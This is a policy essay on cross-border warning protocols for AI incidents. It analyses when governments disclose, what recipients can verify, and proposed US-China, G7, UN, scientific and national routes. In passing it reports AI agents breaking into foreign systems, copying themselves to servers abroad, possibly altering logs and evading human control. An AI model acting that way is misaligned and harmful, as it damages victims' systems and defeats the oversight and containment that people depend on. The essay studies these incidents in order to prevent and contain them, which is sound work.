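
Most of these obstacles work by making a warning expensive for the government that sends it. In the simplest version, a government warns when

*A* > *R*,

where *A* is the loss it avoids through outside help, and *R* is the cost of revealing the incident. Only its own losses count in *A*. The victim's losses do not, unless the government cares about them for some other reason.

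Suppose a company has lost control of an agent, which has copied itself to servers in a rival country. If nobody stops it, the agent will do $500 million of damage to the company's home country. If warned, the rival's engineers would have a 60 percent chance of preventing this, so a warning would save the home country an expected $300 million (*A*). But the warning would also cost it $450 million: $250 million from what the rival learns about the model, $50 million from what it learns about the company's defences, and $150 million from blame, lost business and new trade restrictions. Because the warning would cost more than it saves, the home government stays silent, even if the agent is about to do $2 billion of damage in the rival country.

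Confidentiality lowers *R*. When the two governments have agreed that a first notice need only contain addresses, times and urgent steps, and that the recipient will not publish it, the rival learns less about the model. If this part of the cost falls from $250 million to $150 million, *R* is $350 million, which is still more than $300 million.

Reciprocity gives the sender something to lose by staying silent. Let *V* be the value of the warnings it expects from the rival in future, and *d* the chance that the rival discovers its silence and stops sending them. The government now warns when

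*A* + *dV* > *R*.

If *V* is $200 million and *d* is 40 percent, silence puts $80 million at risk. The left side then comes to $380 million, and the government shares the warning.

Repeated contact changes both sides of the inequality. Engineers who have already worked together work faster, so the chance of stopping the agent might rise from 60 to 70 percent. A recipient who has received several honest notices is less likely to suspect a trick, which might reduce the cost of blame and restrictions from $150 million to $100 million.

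| Arrangement (in $ million) | *A* | *dV* | *R* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0 | 450 | Stay silent |
| Confidentiality | 300 | 0 | 350 | Stay silent |
| Confidentiality and reciprocity | 300 | 80 | 350 | Warn |
| All of these, with repeated contact | 350 | 80 | 300 | Warn |

In this example, reciprocity would not have worked without confidentiality, because $380 million is less than $450 million. The result in the third row also depends on the chance of discovery. If that fell from 40 to 20 percent, silence would put only $40 million at risk, and the government would stay silent again. Services Australia had not noticed the agent in its portal, so a government in OpenAI's position could have assumed that *d* was close to zero. Better monitoring by potential victims would also give other governments a reason to disclose incidents.

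The rival stands to lose $2 billion, far more than the $150 million that separates *A* from *R* at the start. It should therefore be willing to offer something for the warning, such as a promise not to respond with new trade restrictions. But that promise would be hard to believe, since a commerce department can usually find another reason for a restriction it already wanted.

Real governments don't make this calculation, and they consist of agencies with different interests. In a case like WannaCry, a health ministry would gain the most from an early warning, while an intelligence agency would lose the most, and only the intelligence agency knows there is anything to disclose. A protocol could help by settling in advance who decides whether to disclose, so that the agency with the secret doesn't have a veto by default.

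The inequality also helps explain why states stop talking in a crisis. Calling a rival looks weak when the public is angry, so *R* goes up. If relations seem likely to collapse anyway, the expected value of future warnings goes down. Both changes make states more likely to stay silent when a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

### What a recipient could verify

Suppose the rival does get a warning. It can check some of the message on its own machines and almost none of the rest.

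| Statement in the warning | What the recipient can confirm |
|---|---|
| "Our agent entered this server at 22:15" | Usually whether something entered, from the server's own logs, unless the agent altered them |
| "It came in through this flaw" | Whether the flaw exists, since engineers can test for it |
| "We have stopped it" | Whether the known traffic has ended, but not whether a copy is waiting elsewhere |
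| "Nobody told it to do this" | Very little without the developer's records, and not much more with them |
| "There were no other victims" | Almost nothing |

The developer's records would help more if nobody could edit them undetected. Soon after an event, the developer could compute a short fingerprint of each log, called a cryptographic hash, and deposit it with an outside party. Any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. A matching fingerprint can show that the log hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that the log was complete, that the agent hadn't already tampered with it, or that no one gave the agent its orders in an unrecorded conversation.

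The fourth statement in the table is the one that would prevent a war, but it is nearly impossible to verify. Stopping the agent early and sharing the logs would make the statement easier to believe, because an attacker who did this would give up much of the attack's benefit.

The first two statements are enough for the victim to start protecting itself. If they turn out to be false, a hospital might lose an afternoon changing two passwords unnecessarily. A recipient can therefore reasonably act on a warning it thinks is probably wrong, as long as the requested step causes little disruption. Requests to disconnect a power company or close a data centre need much more proof, partly because a hostile government might send a false warning to cause that disruption.

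A treaty limiting development would need far more verification. To check that China was keeping to a cap on training, the United States would have to rule out a hidden training run anywhere, including on rented machines abroad. A government that cheated could gain a lead over one that complied, so each would have a strong motive to cheat and to suspect the other. If the United States stopped training because it wrongly believed China had stopped, it might lose the advantage its officials say matters most.

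Nuclear diplomacy shows the same difference. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on reporting nuclear accidents contained no inspections. The 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles let each side send inspectors to the other's bases and station them at the gates of a missile factory. Each government needed inspections because it was giving up weapons on the assumption that the other was too, whereas sharing a warning does not require either side to disarm.

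### Is a thin channel better than none?

LaRoche calls the hotline "a step in the right direction", and McGuire thinks dialogue can build some confidence even if it achieves little else. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. A channel without definitions also has some practical advantages, because the governments can open it before they agree on what an incident is, and a duty officer can use it for an event that no drafter foresaw.

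The best precedent for an AI hotline is the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The memorandum that created it didn't list events that should trigger a message or oblige either leader to send one. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were heading for the ship to investigate, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an intervention. An AI hotline would have a very similar purpose, and this one worked without the two sides defining what should trigger a message.

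But that channel came with detailed requirements. The memorandum specified the cable route and the equipment, and each government had to keep the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its own leader. Operators tested the line every hour. The published US-China texts contain nothing comparable. Washington and Beijing may have agreed on such details in private, and there could be good reasons to keep some of them, such as a telephone number, secret. However, a public commitment to keep the line staffed would reveal nothing sensitive.

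The opposing view is that an empty channel gives everyone false reassurance that they have dealt with the problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support alone produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Otherwise, an American official could unknowingly give China wrong information because a company had not reported an incident.

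False assurance could also distort how officials interpret silence. Suppose an agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing initially think an American accident and an American attack equally likely. An attacker would not call. If the United States would report 30 percent of its accidents, the chance that this was an accident after a day without a call is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1),

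or about 41 percent. Silence has told Beijing very little. But if Beijing believes that the United States would report 90 percent of its accidents, the same calculation gives about 9 percent, and the officials become fairly sure that they are under attack. An agreement that raised expectations of a call without making calls more likely could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

The channel still seems worth having, since Beijing could also call Washington and ask. But this problem gives both governments reason to make only modest claims about the channel in public, and to judge each other's reliability by the notices they have actually received. A few warnings about minor break-ins, sent when the sender could have stayed silent, would be better evidence of reliability than any agreement the presidents have signed.

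## Which route to working protocols has the strongest case?

Even if Washington and Beijing began exchanging honest warnings, Australia would not receive them directly, because it isn't part of their channel. Neither are most of the countries whose computers an American or Chinese agent might enter. People who want to close that gap would start in different places: with the two leading powers, a few allies, the United Nations, a new scientific body, or each country's own law.

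### The two leading powers

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and two governments can agree on a procedure faster than fifty can. On 7 October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate's commerce and science committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modeled on the Cold War hotline. The Indian news agency IANS reports that the two sides would use it when an AI malfunction, a loss of control or another serious incident threatened either country's security. The two governments had agreed about two weeks earlier to set up an incident channel but had not defined an incident, so her proposal mainly adds a rough description of when to use it.

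The line is one part of a six-point framework, and much of the rest is domestic policy. NIST would write measurable safety requirements for models capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would check those models before release, companies would report serious failures, and the law would protect employees who raised concerns. The US government would also share information about serious incidents with its allies. But the framework is not law, and the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*.

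The number of bilateral lines also grows quickly as more countries take part. Connecting every pair among *n* countries takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrangements, so seven countries need 21 and forty need 780. With a shared list of contact points, forty countries submit forty entries. A US-China line could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between those two governments, but it is a poor model for warning other countries.

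### A few allies

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He wanted something like the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators monitor the financial system and recommend rules that members are not legally bound to adopt. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that the new body would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

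Progress since then has been slow. Solomon pointed to domestic legislation when asked that month whether Canada was leading the effort, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. Carney met Xi Jinping on 17 November. The Canadian account of the meeting records an agreement to strengthen cooperation but names no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen the next day, Carney proposed monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents. On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly" but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*.

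The board Solomon described in September would have missed both of the best-documented break-ins of 2026, because the OpenAI agents involved were still in training or testing. The board would also need to pass on warnings, which would cost much less than testing models. Seven governments could exchange contact points and a one-page form within months, without first agreeing on evaluation methods.

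A group of this kind would include the United States, if it agreed to join, and the G7 could offer other countries access to advanced American models. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for such access at their June summit in Evian, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Washington could include an exchange of warnings in the deal. The drawback is that the G7 leaves out China and every poorer country. The real Financial Stability Board includes China, India, Brazil and South Africa, so Canada could copy its membership as well as its methods. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, would presumably see the need for wider membership, since he told G20 finance ministers in August that many countries had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *Bank of England governor warns advanced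 AI could pose risks*.

### The United Nations

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, dated November 2025, makes the case for a system centred on the United Nations. Its contributors argue that AI risks cross borders whenever data or models do, so rules made by one country or region can't contain them and no country escapes their effects. They also think governance is becoming fragmented because countries differ in wealth, skill and priorities. A UN system would give poorer countries a say and, ideally, clarify what each government and company is responsible for.

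The international part of the work looks manageable, judging by figures in the report. The EU's cybersecurity agency recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322, or about 3 percent, affected more than one member state. AI incidents may cross borders more often, but the figures suggest that a UN office could leave most cases to national authorities.

The US government is unlikely to see the report as neutral. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors came from countries including Brazil, Russia and Sri Lanka. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax took part, but no American frontier developer did. The report describes export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset and borrows a slogan of Chinese foreign policy, "a shared future for humankind". Those choices make it harder to win support for inclusion from the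 US government, whose companies run most of the relevant models, though they don't make the argument for inclusion wrong.

A treaty would be harder still. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines", meaning bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggested that global forums endorse the red lines by 2026 and that governments eventually negotiate a binding treaty. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged at the time that the call was unlikely to change much, largely because of American opposition. None of the international texts compared earlier contains a list of red lines.

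A small UN office could help sooner. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which wouldn't require a treaty. The office could also keep a list of contact points open to every member state, so Chile and Kenya would be on it from the first day.

### A scientific body

On 13 October 2026, several hundred scientists published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models that can carry out cyber operations. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Arab48 counted 406 names on the published list. Other press counts ranged from more than 200 to more than 400, perhaps because people kept signing.

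The letter's signatories want organisations that build or test these models to air-gap them at first, which means physically separating them from outside networks. Engineers would meanwhile develop more reliable forms of isolation and agree on safe ways to let models connect for useful work. The new body would set containment standards, receive compulsory reports of containment failures and keep a registry that the public could eventually read. The signatories distinguish improving how a model behaves from building barriers that hold when it misbehaves, and they think both are necessary.

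An air gap would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. It would also have prevented the Medicare breach, but a disconnected model can't look up published statistics. OpenAI could have given the agent a stored copy of the tables, but developers can't store everything an agent might need, so the signatories treat the air gap as a first precaution rather than a permanent rule.

The proposal specifies what triggers a report, who sends it and who receives it, which is more than most international texts do. But a registry mainly helps people learn from incidents after they happen. News accounts of the letter mention no deadline for reports and no duty to tell the country whose system an agent has entered. The body would also have no legal power over any company until governments granted it. In UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher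 who signed the letter, compares the proposal to independent investigations of air accidents. He has also said that countries can share reports without adopting a single system of regulation.

The body would need a narrow definition of a containment failure. Dagens PS's *Centralbankschefen varnar* reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, recorded more than 1,600 cases of AI systems evading human control in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including more than 300 in July. The observatory finds its cases in public posts on X, so many may be trivial.

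### National law

In 2024, a group of AI scientists proposed that each country first set up an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders (Fortune, 2024). These authorities would cooperate with each other, and an international body would follow in the long term.

This route is attractive because a government can begin without anyone else's consent. In July 2026 Sweden's government made its national cyber security centre the contact point for companies that develop advanced models, as Dagens PS reports. Australia could have done the same with little administrative effort.

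The weakness is that the United States, whose law matters most, imposes no general duty on developers to report control incidents. Other countries can't legislate for it, but they can regulate companies that do business with them. Australia could require any developer with Australian customers to call its contact point within 24 hours of learning that one of its agents has entered a system in Australia. This would have covered OpenAI in the Medicare case without any help from the US government. It wouldn't cover a Chinese laboratory with no customers or assets in Australia, and a similar rule wouldn't help a country whose market is too small for developers to worry about losing.

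### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that much binding international governance will arrive in normal times. Besides the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, they identify three barriers in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. First, international institutions have little enforcement power and work by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing member will accept. Second, companies have far more money and information than their regulators. An industry estimate from December 2025 put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, while the EU allocated €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. Third, governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. Public trust in science and the media has declined, and developers do most of the testing of their own models.

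A crisis can weaken these barriers for a while, because politicians start to see inaction as worse than action. In this account, whether reform follows depends on four conditions: people see the event as a shared threat, someone has recognised authority to respond, institutions or procedures for responding already exist, and the main players' interests stay aligned long enough for the reforms to last.

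The opportunity for an agreement after a crisis is short. Suppose, purely for illustration, that political will halves every six months. About 56 percent would remain after five months (0.5^(5/6)), the time it took to agree the nuclear notification convention, but only about 6 percent would remain for an agreement that took two years.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to write "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Negotiators would fix the core in advance, including the scope, the main obligations and the technical terms. The rest would come in modules that governments could choose to fit the crisis and amend later. Existing bodies would enforce as much of the agreement as possible, and the hardest questions, such as who pays, could wait until adoption. One precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft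 had existed for years before governments were ready to agree on it.

An AI incident protocol is easy to adopt in parts. Governments could adopt the contact points and the first-notice form immediately, and hold draft rules on suspending foreign servers or preserving evidence until an incident makes ministers willing to sign them.

The paper also recommends giving safety institutes formal roles in a crisis and the money to fill them, and having allied institutes form joint rapid-response teams. Developers would build in ways to shut models down. Outside monitors would watch publicly available systems for unusual behaviour, roughly as financial regulators watch trading. Governments would practise investigating together and publicly naming a cause, so that rival explanations don't take hold first.

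The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the paper's best case. It hit all the major economies at once, officials understood how one bank's failure could spread to others, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments created the Financial Stability Board less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could act quickly because they were enlarging a forum the G7 had founded in 1999.

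The same case supports the main objection to the paper, that crisis measures tend to serve whoever is already powerful. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little influence on the new rules, because institutions dominated by rich countries wrote most of them.

Haste is also a problem because it can leave key terms undefined. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The fifteen governments that voted on the resolution did not define terrorism in it, which left each state free to apply the word to its opponents. A rushed rule on "AI incidents" could be just as vague, and a government might use it to demand a foreign company's records about the government's critics.

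Drafting early gives people time to notice such defects, but it doesn't settle who drafts. If only the G7's institutes write the modules, they will have decided the outcome before the crisis starts. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing the drafts and letting other countries propose changes. The paper adds that emergency powers need judicial limits and transparency, and it recommends regional crisis centres and shared technical facilities for countries with less capacity. It calls the whole approach "explicitly second-best".

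Events since the paper came out in March 2026 provide a rough test of its theory. The break-ins that followed resemble another of its cases, the WannaCry attack, which led Britain to reorganise its cyber response but changed little internationally because no institution had the jurisdiction or the tools. In 2026 Australia promised legislation, Britain funded an incident unit and American agencies wrote guidance. Internationally, governments have produced a channel without definitions and a proposal for a board. This fits the theory, but the evidence for it is still thin, because only the financial crisis met all the conditions for lasting international reform, and Wilkinson and colleagues drew those conditions partly from that crisis.

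### Three kinds of sceptic

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. He may well be right, and Walsh agrees that basic measures such as isolating the test environment could have prevented some of them. But the case for a reporting system doesn't depend on who is right about existential risk. Airlines routinely report engineering failures, and other airlines learn from them. LeCun's view is a better argument against creating an expensive new institution, since an existing standards committee could publish rules for sandboxes.

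Others think existing institutions and cyber defences are enough. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. In an open letter reported by DW, companies including Cisco, IBM and SAP asked governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. The practical case for this position is strong, because most of the known control incidents were break-ins and Sweden has shown that giving a cyber centre the extra task requires little. The case is weaker for incidents that don't look like cyberattacks. It also depends on the developer reporting the incident, and relying on the AI Act doesn't help a hospital outside the EU, in Chile for example.

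The remaining sceptics worry that global rules would slow useful technology or protect the companies that already lead. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected when Anthropic's chief executive asked Washington to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. CityNews reports that he warned of "regulatory capture" by a few firms in Silicon Valley and called published odds of human extinction misleading because they are gut feelings.

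His concern applies most to containment standards, because a secure test facility may cost a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million facility would take 0.05 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $50 million one. A duty to report costs very little until something goes wrong, so it is much harder to call a barrier to competition. It could still become a nuisance if several countries used different forms and deadlines, which is a reason to agree on one form early.

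### Comparing the routes

The entries below are judgments based on the evidence so far, and the speeds in particular are guesses about politics.

| Route | Speed | Frontier developers covered | Affected states included | Dependence on US-China relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Quick to open, slow to define | Most, if both governments require reports at home | Only two | Complete |
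| G7, safety institutes or a stability board | Months for contact points, longer for joint testing | American and European ones, if Washington takes part | Mostly rich allies at first | Low, but high dependence on Washington |
| UN office | Perhaps a year or two | Few without national laws | All that want to join | Moderate |
| UN treaty | Many years | All, if both powers ratify | All that ratify | Very high |
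| Scientific body | A year or more for standards and a registry | Volunteers, until governments make reporting compulsory | Potentially all | Moderate |
| National law | Weeks for a contact point, a year or more for a statute | Those based or doing business in the country | Each protects mainly itself | Low |

National law combined with a small group of countries that others can join has the strongest case. It is the only combination that could start soon, cover American developers without waiting for Congress, and keep working if the US and China stopped talking. A few governments would pass the same short duty to warn, with a common form and deadline, and exchange contact points. Any country that could staff a contact line could join. The Financial Stability Board grew in a similar way from a G7 forum, though its members should have admitted other countries before the financial crisis rather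 than after it.

The other routes can then do the work that this group does badly. The United States and China could use the same form on their own line. A UN office could maintain the list for countries outside the group, and a scientific body could collect the final reports and use them to write containment standards. Wilkinson and colleagues' draft modules could cover actions that governments won't promise yet.

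This plan could fail if the US administration treated a foreign duty to warn as regulation of American companies and responded with tariffs or restrictions on access to models. A group of countries would be harder to punish than Australia alone, and the duty would require only one telephone call, but the administration might still retaliate.

Some disagreements would remain even if it did. The October signatories want containment failures made public, while companies and intelligence agencies have reasons to keep some details secret permanently. Delaying publication would satisfy only some on each side. Governments also disagree about when China should join. Leaving it out would exclude many frontier developers, but American officials would probably share less if it joined from the start.

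The deepest disagreement is over who may stop a company from testing or releasing a model. Cantwell wants independent audits before release, the signatories want models disconnected until engineers can contain them reliably, and the Trump administration wants companies to make voluntary promises. A warning system can operate without agreement on this, and its records would give all of them better evidence, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to let a company take with other countries' computers.
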